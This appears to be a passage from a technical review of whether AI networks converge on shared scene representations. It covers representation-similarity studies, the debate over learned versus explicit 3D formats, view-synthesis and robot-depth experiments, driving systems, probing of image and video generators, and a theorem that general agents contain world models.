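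Better language models agreed more with vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on a range of visual tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. But the highest score between vision and language was about 0.16, meaning the two models shared fewer than two of ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

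Later work has mostly narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that model size inflates some of the usual measures. Embeddings with more dimensions look more alike by chance when the number of test items stays the same. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, and deeper networks offer more chances of a lucky one. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption belonged to which picture and recomputed the whole score many times. They then took the level τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed and rescaled the real score s, whose maximum is 1:

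$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the pairwise similarities. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the nearest-neighbour score's correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or the overall arrangement.

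Even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection from which each model's neighbours are drawn. With only 1,024 items, two models may share a neighbour only because the collection has just one other picture of a car. With millions of items, a vision model's nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose, while a language model's is a caption about the same make. The score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew to 15 million items. The lower score is still far above chance, but it amounts to about one shared neighbour for every dozen items. A larger collection makes the test harder for any two models, but pairs that handle the same kind of data, such as two vision models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

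Agreement did hold steady when they enlarged the neighbourhood in proportion to the collection, so that it always contained the nearest 1% of items. The original experiment used ten neighbours out of 1,024 items, which is also about 1%, so its result and the local agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction probably reflect the same broad overlap in categories.

Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the gap. Koepke and colleagues wrote captions of up to 500 words for a standard set of photographs, and agreement stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words. On a measure that compares the full ordering of distances, vision and language models reached 51–58% of the agreement that two vision models reach with each other. The link between language models' ability and their agreement with vision models has also weakened. When ability was measured by tests of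 reasoning and knowledge, the line fitted to the 2024 models predicted newer models' agreement with vision models worse than guessing the newer models' average would have. The trend partly continued on two older language benchmarks.

Shared architecture may account for some of the resemblance between networks of the same type. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found a CKA similarity of 0.864 between untrained networks and 0.612 between trained ones, which means training had made them less alike. Gröger and colleagues found that width inflates CKA, so part of the higher figure could be an artefact.

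*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, argues that similarity scores do not establish what a network's internal state is about. For example, two networks could group the same photographs because both respond to a carpet texture that usually accompanies sofas. The critique recommends studying how a system uses its internal states in tasks.

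The measure is also of limited use for finding a canonical form. Rotating all of a network's embeddings together changes the numbers in them but leaves every inner product the same. A perfect score would therefore show that two networks represent the same scenes as similar, but not that they record the sofa's position in the same way, or at all.

Evidence on spatial records is thin. Koepke and colleagues cite work by Hadgi and colleagues (2025) in which networks trained only on 3D data agreed less with other networks, unless the researchers carefully selected part of the embedding. Huh and colleagues noted in 2024 that robotics had no standard way of representing the state of the world. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the question to world models, which learn to predict future observations, often given an agent's actions. It describes convergence in that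 setting as still largely unexplored.

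## Whether learned perception makes scene formats unnecessary

Engineers can manage without a canonical representation, but they must still either choose a format for the scenes a robot stores or let a network learn a latent representation. Vincent Sitzmann, who leads the Scene Representation Group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued for learned representations in his early 2026 essay *The flavor of the bitter lesson for computer vision*. He wrote that "computer vision as we know it is about to go away". In his view, researchers were still tuning models for separate tasks such as tracking points, outlining objects and reconstructing 3D shape, while world models skipped those steps and solved a far more general problem.

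### Sitzmann's argument from action

The essay's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Perception serves action, so only success in action can test it.
2. Networks can now learn to act directly from images.
3. Human-designed intermediate steps eventually lose to general methods that learn from more data with more computation.
4. Therefore 3D formats and camera poses (the position and orientation of each camera) will drop out of embodied AI, which is AI that controls a body such as a robot or a car.

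Sitzmann's essay has a thought experiment set in a room, and a similar one works for the photographed room. Suppose a robot has to carry a book from the low table to the sofa. A conventional system works out where its camera is, reconstructs the surfaces, divides them into objects and plans a path through the result. The reconstruction is only a means of moving the book. A network that turns images directly into movements is judged by whether it delivers the book, and if it does, it hardly matters whether it contains anything like a mesh.

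The premise about general learning comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Sutton argued that AI researchers repeatedly built their own ideas about thinking into their systems, and that this proved a waste of time once enough computation became available. His vision examples include edges and generalized cylinders, which are close to the contents of Marr's primal sketch and 3D models. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes a hard reading of the lesson, that scale is all anyone needs, from a soft one, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically done worse than methods relying on computation. The soft reading is easier to defend and makes Sitzmann's conclusion a reasonable forecast, but it only describes a pattern and doesn't show which human-designed steps will be outperformed, or when.

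Sitzmann qualifies his own forecast, accepting that 3D formats will keep a place in computer-aided design (CAD) and in interfaces for people, and doubting that today's video models are the finished product. In a response titled *Why I Don't Work on 3D Anymore*, a former junior labmate interprets his point as being that video may be far from the final solution but is the easiest kind of training to scale up.

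In *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models* (Woods, 2026), a profile published by MIT, Sitzmann names two problems with world models. The first is that they produce pixels, and "pixels don't control a robot". The second is that they don't keep a consistent record of what is out of view. In a video model that imitates the game Minecraft, a player can look at a mountain, turn away, and turn back to find that it has vanished or changed shape. Woods reports that solving this "goldfish problem" will take new architectures that keep a consistent internal map of places outside the camera's view. Such a map would be a scene representation, so Sitzmann's position is compatible with a robot that has a memory of the room, as long as training determines the form of that memory.

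### The reply from Brown University

Other researchers disagree about how widely the lesson applies. The workshop *Bitter and non-bitter lessons* listed Sitzmann's talk alongside one titled "Mid-level vision is dead; long live mid-level vision!". The most direct reply to his essay is *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision*, a blog post that a Brown University research group published on 25 February 2026.

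The post argues that vision has purposes other than action. Engineers use it to measure things precisely, film-makers to create effects, virtual-reality artists to build scenes for headsets, and scientists to record how animals behave. This is a good objection to the premise as Sitzmann states it, but it does little to weaken his conclusion, which concerns robots and cars. Several of the examples also fall under his exception for design and human interfaces. Brown University goes further and wants vision to provide an understanding of the physical world that does not depend on any action. Soatto and Chiuso's theory shows why that is difficult, because a record that can answer every possible question must keep everything in the image.

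The post concedes that learning to act directly from images may work for navigation and for simple picking and placing. It argues that single-camera video probably can't teach a robot to use its hands as well as an ape does, because it lacks detail about contact and force. It predicts that progress will come from combining 3D reconstructions, simulation and touch. But a network could train on all of these and still store what it learned in a latent representation, so the objection applies to training only on ordinary video, not to learned representations.

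The post's most useful point is that 3D structure is not a human invention. A lamp stands some distance from a sofa whether or not anyone has a mesh of the room. Meshes, point clouds (sets of measured points in space) and radiance fields are different ways of encoding such facts. Doctors treat a CT scan as raw data, although a computer has to reconstruct it from X-ray projections, and Brown University proposes treating 3D reconstructions of rooms in the same way. Sitzmann's conclusion therefore has to be judged separately for formats and for measurements, because a robot could abandon meshes and still benefit from measured distances. A reconstruction treated as data can still be inaccurate, because software that reconstructs a room from photographs relies on assumptions that a mirror can violate.

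The post also suggests that models trained on 3D data need fewer examples. It gives these figures:

| Model | Training data |
|---|---|
| Video generators | Millions of hours of footage |
| DreamDojo, a world model for robots | 44,000 hours of video |
| Image generators | Billions of pictures |
| TRELLIS, a generator of 3D objects | Under 1 million 3D objects |
| DUSt3R and VGGT, which reconstruct scenes from photographs | 8–20 million pairs of images and point clouds |
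| A model for CT scans | 150,000 scans |

These numbers do not settle the question, because the models do different jobs and the units are not comparable. At 24 frames a second, 44,000 hours of video contain about 3.8 billion frames, but most are nearly identical to their neighbours. TRELLIS produces 3D objects, while a video generator must also depict crowds and running water. Brown University itself notes that DUSt3R and VGGT benefited from earlier training on 2D images, which the figures exclude, and that the advantage "requires further quantification".

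A system that needs fewer examples is not necessarily cheaper to train, because each example may cost more. *Why I Don't Work on 3D Anymore* says its author left the subject because there was no cheap 3D data, whereas people upload video to the internet for free every day. A fairer test would give competing systems the same task and data, and vary only how much 3D knowledge their designers built in.

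### View synthesis without built-in geometry

Novel view synthesis comes closest to such a test, because researchers can compare each synthesised picture with a real photograph. The usual score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{M^{2}}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

M is the largest value a pixel can take, and MSE is the average squared difference between the pixels of the two pictures. A gain of 3 decibels means about half the squared error.

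*LVSM* (2024) established the design for systems with almost no built-in geometry. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. The transformer receives a few photographs, the camera pose of each, and the line of sight of every pixel in the new picture. It relates these inputs to one another and outputs the pixels' colours. It has no surfaces, densities or ellipsoids, and no formula for adding up light along a ray. One version first condenses the photographs into a latent representation of the scene, and another produces the new picture directly from the photographs.

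Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Less You Depend, The More You Learn*, trained LVSM and two splat-based systems, MVSplat and NoPoSplat, on growing shares of the property videos in RealEstate10K. NoPoSplat does not receive the camera poses of the input photographs, so they also built PT-LVSM, a version of LVSM that works without them. They tested every system on the same 7,286 scenes, with these results in decibels:

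| Training scenes | MVSplat (splats, poses given) | LVSM (latent, poses given) | NoPoSplat (splats, input poses unknown) | PT-LVSM (latent, input poses unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 | 25.24 | 25.67 | 25.09 | 20.80 |
| 4,121 | 26.06 | 26.52 | 25.33 | 22.92 |
| 16,449 | 26.38 | 27.11 | 25.43 | 24.54 |
| 66,033 | 26.45 | 27.60 | 25.46 | 26.00 |

With few scenes and unknown poses, built-in geometry gave an advantage of more than 4 decibels, but this disappeared with the largest training set. The final fourfold increase in data improved each splat system by less than 0.1 decibels, LVSM by 0.49 and PT-LVSM by 1.46. Wang and colleagues conclude that built-in geometry helps a system that has little data but restricts one that has plenty. The results mostly fit that conclusion. However, when poses were given, LVSM already had a better PSNR than MVSplat on the smallest set, though MVSplat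 did better there on two measures of structural and perceptual similarity. The systems also differ in more than their use of splats, and other splat systems might not level off as these two did.

Removing pose labels from training worked better still. Wang and colleagues built another version, UP-LVSM, that learns its own camera description from the pictures, and its score rose from 21.03 decibels on the smallest set to 28.82 on the largest. They attribute the improvement to avoiding errors in the labels, which usually come from software such as COLMAP that estimates camera positions by matching points between photographs.

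The results in *RayZer* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) are consistent with that explanation. RayZer estimates a camera for every picture, builds a latent representation from about half of them, and renders the others from their estimated cameras. It is trained only on the difference between the rendered and real pictures. On two collections where COLMAP had supplied the poses, RayZer scored higher than LVSM, by 24.36 decibels to 23.69 on one and 27.48 to 27.00 on the other. On computer-generated objects, where the poses were exact, LVSM scored higher, by 32.34 to 31.52.

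RayZer still used some geometry. It turned each estimated camera into a map of the pixels' lines of sight, and removing that map lowered image quality by 1.6 decibels. Its test was also lenient in one respect, because RayZer estimated the target camera from the target picture itself.

This leniency concealed a serious fault, which Mitchel, Ryu and Sitzmann (2025), in *True Self-Supervised Novel View Synthesis is Transferable*, brought out. They extracted a camera path from one video and asked the system to follow the same path in a different scene. If Z^A is the camera path from video A and S^B is the record of scene B, then rendering S^B with Z^A should produce the pictures that a camera on that path would have taken in B:

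$$\mathrm{Render}(S^{B}, Z^{A}) \approx I^{B}$$

The test applied camera poses from one video to another, using 4,000 pairs of videos from each of four collections, and used VGGT to estimate the camera path in the rendered pictures. RayZer and an older system called RUST failed because their "poses" described how to blend the available pictures. An instruction such as "halfway between these two frames" gives the right result in the original video, but produces a different camera movement in a video whose frames are spaced differently.

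Their own system, XFactor, starts by learning from two pictures at a time, so it cannot produce a picture by blending between others. Training also uses two copies of each pair, with complementary parts covered. The network has to extract the camera movement from the parts visible in one copy and use it to draw the parts visible in the other, so it gains little by passing image content through the pose code. XFactor scored more than five times as high as RayZer and RUST on a measure of agreement between camera paths.

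XFactor doesn't represent cameras by rotation and translation, and it performed worse when required to. On the DL3DV collection, a two-picture system trained without the masking method scored 39.4 out of 100 on that measure with free-form pose codes and 26.4 with standard rotations and translations. The full method scored 44.8. Giving both parts of the network an extra picture to work from reduced this score to 6.3, so preventing the shortcut mattered more than the format of the poses. XFactor still blurs or warps views far from the given pictures, but it is good evidence for Sitzmann's claim that networks don't need human-designed camera poses, even though they still have to learn something that does the same job.

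*E-RayZer* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) returns to explicit geometry in place of RayZer's shortcut. Jiang and colleagues had tried replacing RayZer's latent record with Gaussian splats, but training failed. Zhao and colleagues made it work by starting with pictures that overlap almost completely and gradually moving to harder sets. E-RayZer estimated camera poses much better than RayZer and sometimes matched a version of VGGT trained with pose and depth labels. It also transferred better to other 3D tasks. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the splats, because Zhao and colleagues also used more training data and removed the frame numbers that had encouraged RayZer to blend.

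*LagerNVS* (Szymanowicz, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions that the debate often conflates: whether a scene should be stored in a 3D format, and whether 3D data should help train the network. LagerNVS stores a latent representation and uses a network to render each view. Given four pictures of a DL3DV scene, it scored 27.56 decibels, against 22.30 for DepthSplat, a splat system trained on the same data.

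The encoder in Szymanowicz and colleagues' model started from the weights of VGGT, which had been trained on explicit 3D labels. In a smaller experiment, starting from VGGT gave 21.02 decibels, compared with 18.03 from random weights and 18.17 from DINOv2, a network trained on ordinary pictures. The 3D training therefore roughly halved the squared error, and training on ordinary pictures did not provide the same benefit. The VGGT part also needed further training. When it was frozen, the score fell to 19.01, because VGGT had learned to discard colours and reflections, which are needed to produce pictures but not to recover shape.

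Latent systems also now need less computation to train. In *Scaling View Synthesis Transformers*, a study from Sitzmann's laboratory, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2026) beat the best LVSM score with about half the training computation. They also found steady gains over a thousandfold range of computation, but they measured this scaling only for latent systems, so the study doesn't show whether splats would have performed worse. Some designers still find explicit geometry useful. *GenNVS* (2026) adds a 3D reconstruction to a system that invents unseen parts of a scene, and reports more consistent foreground objects than competing systems produce. The quality of its output depends partly on how accurate the reconstruction is.

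Some tasks that seemed to require reconstructing the scene can be done without it. *Extending a Large View Synthesis Model for Multi-view Panoptic Segmentation* (2026) took a view synthesis network trained only on colour images and used it to carry labels such as "sofa" to new viewpoints. The network had learned which parts of two views correspond, so it could move labels between them as easily as colours, although the categories themselves had to come from elsewhere.

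### Robots with and without depth

By Sitzmann's own premise, pictures are a poor substitute for action, so robot experiments are a better test. Many of them compare colour cameras with depth cameras, which measure the distance to each visible point. *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* (Rasool, Pack and Ahmed, 2026) tries to explain why some earlier studies found that depth helped while others avoided it.

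They worked in simulation, where they could change one flaw at a time. A simulated arm had to pick up a cube or stack one cube on another. Its control method imitated demonstrations and planned 16 small movements at once. They trained each version eight times from different random starts and tested each result on 200 attempts. They used readings from a real wrist camera to estimate how noisy its depth values were and how often they were missing. The table gives the success rate with colour alone, then the change in percentage points when they added depth.

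| Task and image network | Colour only | With depth, realistic noise, no gaps | With depth, realistic noise and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up, ResNet-18 | 47.9% | +9.9 | −1.3 |
| Pick up, DINOv2 | 76.2% | +9.9 | +1.8 |
| Pick up, MoGe-2 | 69.0% | +10.0 | +0.3 |
| Stack, ResNet-18 | 43.9% | +19.3 | +6.4 |

Complete depth data helped even when its noise was twenty times worse than the real camera's. When gaps covered about a sixth of the wrist image, depth gave no statistically detectable gain. The cause was a second input marking the missing pixels. Networks trained with gaps largely learned to ignore depth. Blanking it out at test time lowered their performance by only 3 to 18 points, compared with 35 to 52 points for networks trained on complete depth. When Rasool and colleagues filled each gap from the nearest valid pixel and marked the filled pixels as valid, most of the benefit returned.

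Part of that benefit may be unrelated to geometry. On the stacking task, adding a depth channel with a constant value, and so no information, improved the result by 9.1 points. Rasool and colleagues attribute about half of the improvement on that task to the extra network parts. They tested only small imitation policies, not the large models that Sitzmann has in mind.

Converting depth images, which are fairly raw measurements, into point clouds has produced mixed results. In *RoboManipBaselines* (2025), a policy that used colourless point clouds stayed reliable under visual disturbances that hurt a colour-based one, but its success depended strongly on the depth camera. *StereoPolicy* (2026) gave a network colour images from two side-by-side cameras, which did better with them than with colour from one camera, colour plus depth, or point clouds. Without careful cropping and sampling, the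 point-cloud policies' success rates could drop to zero. The two images contain the information needed to work out distance, and the network could use it without conversion into points.

Point clouds have an advantage when the camera moves, because the points can stay in the robot's coordinates. *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies* (2026) confirmed that a point-cloud policy's performance dropped little when the cameras moved. But VGP, a policy that used camera images instead, had a similarly small drop and succeeded more often, even though the point-cloud policy was given the simulator's perfect outline of each object.

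The clearest recent gain from depth comes from *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), whose agents explore a task and then write a program that performs it. Depth raised their average score over three tasks by 17.3 points. On a toast-making task, the agent with depth measured three points on a slice of bread to calculate its tilt. The agent without depth moved the robot by known amounts and built a rough camera model from how the picture changed. It still had to guess how far down to press the toaster's lever, and 36 of its 45 attempts failed at that step.

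That agent built a camera model because it was useful, not because a designer required it, which is some evidence against the prediction that camera poses will disappear. However, a network that outputs movements directly may not need the explicit numbers that a code-writing agent needs. Together, the robot studies support Brown University's distinction between measured distance, which often helps, and any particular encoding of it, which may not. They provide less evidence about scale. Rasool and colleagues used 150 demonstrations for the picking task, far too few to show what happens when a robot has as much data as a language model.

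### Lane lines, lead cars and objects on the road

Evidence from driving draws on larger datasets but lacks controlled comparisons. Comma.ai sells a device that runs openpilot, a driver-assistance program that steers and controls speed while a person supervises. Early versions detected lane lines and used them to keep the car in its lane. Schäfer (2024), in *Autonomy*, describes how the company removed that step. In March 2021 it released an optional model that steered well without instructions to stay between the lines, and in July 2022 this became the default. By 2024 openpilot was driving more than half the miles covered by a fleet of over 10,000 devices.

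To remove the lane detector, comma.ai also had to change how it trained the network. A network that only copies the path a human would probably take drifts out of its lane, so the company trained it in a simulator where it could practise correcting its position. The simulator estimated the depth of each scene and redrew it from a slightly different place. This worked poorly for reflections, which have no proper depth, and for areas the original video does not show, such as what lies behind a parked van. The company therefore began replacing the simulator with a generative model, which removed explicit geometry from training as well as from steering.

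Speed control changed more slowly. Openpilot had long combined radar measurements with the model's predictions to slow down for the car in front. In November 2022 comma.ai released a version that learned speed control directly from human driving. Two years later, learned speed control was still an experimental setting, and the standard release still used radar.

Waymo, whose cars carry passengers without a human driver, has kept more structure. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, its system has three parts. A vision-language model processes the whole scene, which helps in unusual situations, such as a police officer directing traffic around a crash. A faster module combines data from cameras and lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, and divides the scene into dozens of objects. A third part uses both outputs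 to choose what the car does.

Training determines what Waymo's system stores about each object, whereas the old kind of object list recorded set properties of each vehicle, such as its speed and turn signal. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. Understanding AI suspects that the method resembles one Waymo published in 2024, which gives each object a vector of learned numbers. The result would be a hybrid in which people choose to represent the scene as a list of objects, but the meaning of the numbers for each object comes from training. Error signals pass through all three parts during training, so the whole system learns from driving, as Sitzmann recommends.

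Dolgov gives speed and accuracy as reasons for keeping the object module, for example when something appears from behind a parked car. The module also helps with validation, because engineers can check whether it found every object before they examine what the car did. Tesla made the opposite choice. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company had liked its explicit modular system because it was much easier to debug, but gave it up because human values were so hard to write down as code.

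None of this shows which design drives better, because Waymo has lidar and no driver to correct mistakes, while comma.ai's customers must be ready to take over. The histories do show that steering did not require lane lines, and that a company can train a system end to end and still decide that the system should represent objects.

### Records that people can inspect and edit

Explicit formats can be useful for validation even if they don't make a robot more capable. Even if a network with a latent record could carry the book to the sofa as reliably as any planner, the robot's owner might still want to check, before it moved, which book it would pick up and whether its route crossed the wet part of the floor.

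Quartey's Brown University doctoral dissertation, *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), divides this concern into questions about intention (did the robot understand the request?), action (did its actions have the intended effects?) and the world (does its internal record still match the room?). Quartey uses learned models for perception and movement, and explicit structures where a person or a planner needs to check something.

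One of his examples is an instruction to bring a red book from a table to a sofa. A planner can describe the situation with true-or-false statements, such as "the book is on the table" and "the robot is holding the book". Each action has conditions and effects. Picking up the book requires an empty gripper, and afterwards the robot is holding it. The planner looks for a sequence in which each action makes the next one possible. If the owner also wants a vase moved, the planner can reuse the same actions. The instruction can also include rules about the whole journey, such as avoiding part of the room. A description of the final state would leave these rules out.

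Quartey's LIMP system uses language and vision models to turn a spoken-style request into such rules and a map of the relevant objects, both of which a person can inspect. His REALM system keeps a photorealistic scene made of Gaussian splats. Before the robot moves an object, REALM predicts how the scene will change. Afterwards, it corrects the affected part and saves the result for the next instruction. A third system, PACTS, learns movements together with predictions of which statements they will make true. If a grasp fails to make "the robot is holding the book" true, the planner can detect this and try something else.

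These checks are reliable only if the record they use is accurate. If the splats put the book ten centimetres from its real position, a planner can prove that its plan satisfies every rule and the gripper will still miss the book. Quartey therefore describes his robots' behaviour as open to assessment "under the assumptions of their models". His trial of REALM is also small, covering two successive instructions in a garden scene.

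Inspection also helps more when the robot acts on the same record that the person sees. A car could display a perfect object list while another part of the network controlled the brakes. Waymo's engineers can check whether the object module found a pedestrian, but they have to test separately whether the rest of the system responds. In REALM, the planner takes its geometry from the scene that people can inspect, so a correction to the scene changes the next plan.

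Explicit formats also make scenes easier to edit. Moving an armchair is simple in an object list or a scene program, but in a latent representation nobody may know which numbers to change, or what else would change with them. Sitzmann's exception for human interfaces covers editing, but it is broader than it seems, because people also have to instruct, correct and certify robots. Embodied AI may therefore keep some formats for supervision even if they are unnecessary for control.

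A robot could perhaps keep a latent record for its own use and translate it into an object list whenever someone asks. The translation would be trustworthy only if the latent record contained the facts in the list and the robot's behaviour depended on those facts.

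## What trained networks encode about scenes

Researchers test whether a latent record contains a particular fact by training a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen property from a network's internal activity. To test whether the network's behaviour depends on that fact, they change the activity and observe how the output changes. Both methods can show whether a network that was never given a scene format has formed something like one.

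### Depth and foreground in an image generator

An influential early study is by Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*. They examined Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step until a picture remains. The version they used had learned from pictures and captions, with no depth data. They built their depth probe as follows:

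1. They generated 1,000 pictures in 15 steps each and removed unsuitable ones, such as distorted objects and flat comic art, which left 617.
2. A separate network, MiDaS, estimated the relative depth of every pixel in the finished pictures. These estimates served as the correct answers.
3. They froze Stable Diffusion's weights and recorded the activity of one layer at one step. In a typical layer, this is a grid of 16 by 16 positions with 1,280 numbers at each.
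4. Using 246 of the pictures, they fitted one weight per number, so that the weighted sum at each position came as close as possible to the depth there.
5. They tested the probe on the other 371 pictures.

If **a**ᵤ is the list of numbers at position u and **w** the list of weights, the predicted depth is simply

$$\hat d_u=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a}_u$$

A similar probe sorted pixels into the picture's main object and its background.

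The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could compute the property itself. A large network trained to estimate depth from the raw pixels of the photographed room would probably succeed, but that would not show that the pixels already contained a depth map. Even a weighted sum of 1,280 numbers might fit an accidental pattern, so Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure on a copy of Stable Diffusion with random weights. If the probe's accuracy did not depend on what the network had learned, the probe would do about as well on the copy.

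The probes did much worse on the random network than on the trained one. Chen and colleagues scored the object probe by its Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap of the predicted and correct regions divided by their combined size. It scored 0.85 on the trained network and at best 0.30 on the random one. The depth error was 0.47 and at least 0.95, respectively. The object probe could outline the main object as early as the second step, when the picture still looked like noise. In one picture of a hotel room, a probe found the layout by step 5, while MiDaS, working from the unfinished picture, failed until step 11.

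A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Depth, for example, could be a by-product that later layers ignore. To test this, Chen and colleagues moved the outline of the main object by 90 to 120 pixels both vertically and horizontally in a picture 512 pixels wide. They kept the probe fixed and adjusted the network's activity until the probe's output matched the moved outline. The network then finished the picture from the same prompt and starting noise.

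The object usually moved. The median Dice coefficient between the new outline and the object in the finished picture was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the object in the original picture. A similar change to the depth map gave a median error of 0.63, compared with 1.02 without the change. This is stronger evidence than a readout because the probe had no part in drawing the picture. The match was far from perfect, though, and the outlines and depth maps used as correct answers came from other networks, which also make mistakes.

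A depth map and a single outline also provide much less information than a list of objects. They separate a sofa from the wall behind it but do not give the number of armchairs. In a few hand-made examples, Chen and colleagues copied an object's depth into another part of the internal depth map, and another object appeared at that place in the picture. The view synthesis network that carried labels such as "sofa" to new viewpoints is more recent evidence of object structure, though people had to supply the categories.

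### Consistent geometry in video models

Depth in one picture describes a scene only partially. Like Marr's 2.5D sketch, it gives distances from one camera but does not locate objects in coordinates that several cameras share. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, tested whether networks encode this fuller structure. They ran real videos through frozen networks and trained a probe on the activity for four frames of each video. The probe had to estimate the depth of every pixel, the camera's movement between frames, and the position of every visible point in one set of coordinates.

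They used two video collections, CO3Dv2, whose videos circle single objects, and DL3DV, whose videos show large cluttered scenes. The point errors below are multiplied by ten, and lower is better. The pose score is the share of frame pairs whose estimated rotation and direction of travel are both within a given error tolerance, averaged over all tolerances from 0 to 30 degrees. A perfect score is 1.

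| Network | What it learned from | Point error, objects | Point error, scenes | Pose score, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Single pictures | 0.559 | 2.814 | 0.245 |
| V-JEPA | Video | 0.439 | 1.576 | 0.558 |
| CogVideoX | Video | 0.485 | 1.748 | 0.486 |
| Aether | CogVideoX plus 3D training | 0.501 | 1.566 | 0.527 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | Video | 0.391 | 1.306 | 0.607 |
| WAN2.1-14B | Video | 0.284 | 1.051 | 0.660 |
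| Fast3R | Pictures with 3D labels | 0.262 | 1.379 | 0.637 |

The best video generator, WAN2.1-14B, came close to Fast3R on objects (CO3Dv2) and beat it on scenes (DL3DV), although Fast3R was trained to predict 3D points. Fast3R's training data included CO3Dv2 but not DL3DV, so the comparison on scenes is fairer.

This probe was a small transformer that compared the four frames, so it could do far more by itself than a weighted sum. The DINOv2 row helps to show how much, because DINOv2 processed each frame separately and any agreement between frames had to come from the probe. DINOv2's depth error on scenes was 0.534, better than V-JEPA's 0.613, but its point error was by far the highest. Given photographs of the room, a network like this would encode that the lamp is nearer than the wall in each one, but place the lamp in a different position each time.

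Even the best results are rough. With a maximum tolerance of only 5 degrees, WAN2.1-14B's pose score on scenes fell to 0.136. Most of the visible errors were around the edges of objects. Extra 3D training did not reliably help. Aether, which had it, did better than CogVideoX on scenes but slightly worse on objects. The larger of two WAN models had 23% less point error, but the larger of two CogVideoX models had 2% more. WAN's developers had also trained the larger model on more high-quality data, and Huang and colleagues could not separate the effects of size and data because they used models released by others.

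The information was useful for reconstruction. Huang and colleagues trained the reconstruction network VGGT from scratch on these two fairly small collections, once with its usual DINO image features and once with frozen WAN features. The WAN features reduced the point error on scenes from 2.751 to 1.034.

These results are compatible with the "goldfish problem", in which a generated mountain vanishes when the player looks away. The probe received real footage, in which objects persist when the camera turns away. A network can extract consistent geometry from such footage and still fail to maintain it when generating a long video. Huang and colleagues mention major inconsistencies of this kind in generators that other researchers had adapted with small amounts of 3D data.

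### What an agent's choices reveal

A probe requires access to a network's internal activity, whereas *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) relies only on an agent's choices. It proves that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, and that an algorithm can recover this model from what the agent would do under different goals.

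*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people use "world model" to mean many things, including video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an estimate of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.

Their theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its probabilities never change and that the agent sees the complete state. The agent must have at least two actions and be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out a vase that stays broken. Its choices must be deterministic. It must also be competent at goals made of up to n steps in sequence, including goals that offer alternatives. Competent means that its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. The error of the recovered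 model then satisfies

$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a robot pulls a sticky drawer that opens half the time. Its goal is to see the drawer open either on at most k of the next 100 pulls or on more than k, and it has to commit to one alternative with its first move. A competent robot picks the more likely one. When k is 10 it should choose "more than k", and when k is 90 it should choose "at most k". The value of k at which it switches reveals its estimate of the probability that the drawer opens.

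With P = 0.5 and n = 101, the formula limits the error to 0.07 if the robot succeeds as often as the best possible agent. If it succeeds only half as often, the limit rises to 0.10. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the limit is 0.014 even for the best possible agent, which is larger than the probability itself. A capable agent can therefore be ignorant of rare events without contradicting the theorem.

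Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain a world model. Robots like Herbert, the can collector, whose parts mostly reacted to current readings, may therefore not have needed one. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the average error of the recovered models still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state or choose partly at random, and shows that less general agents already contain enough information to recover a world model.

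The theorem doesn't determine the form of the model. The algorithm uses only the agent's choices, so it would recover the same probabilities from two robots that always chose alike, even if one planned with a list of objects and the other used latents to turn images into movements. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) contains a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. They also take the list of states as given, so someone still has to decide whether a loose cushion has its own state. The theorem therefore doesn't support a canonical representation or any particular scene format.

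### Two networks that draw the same skull

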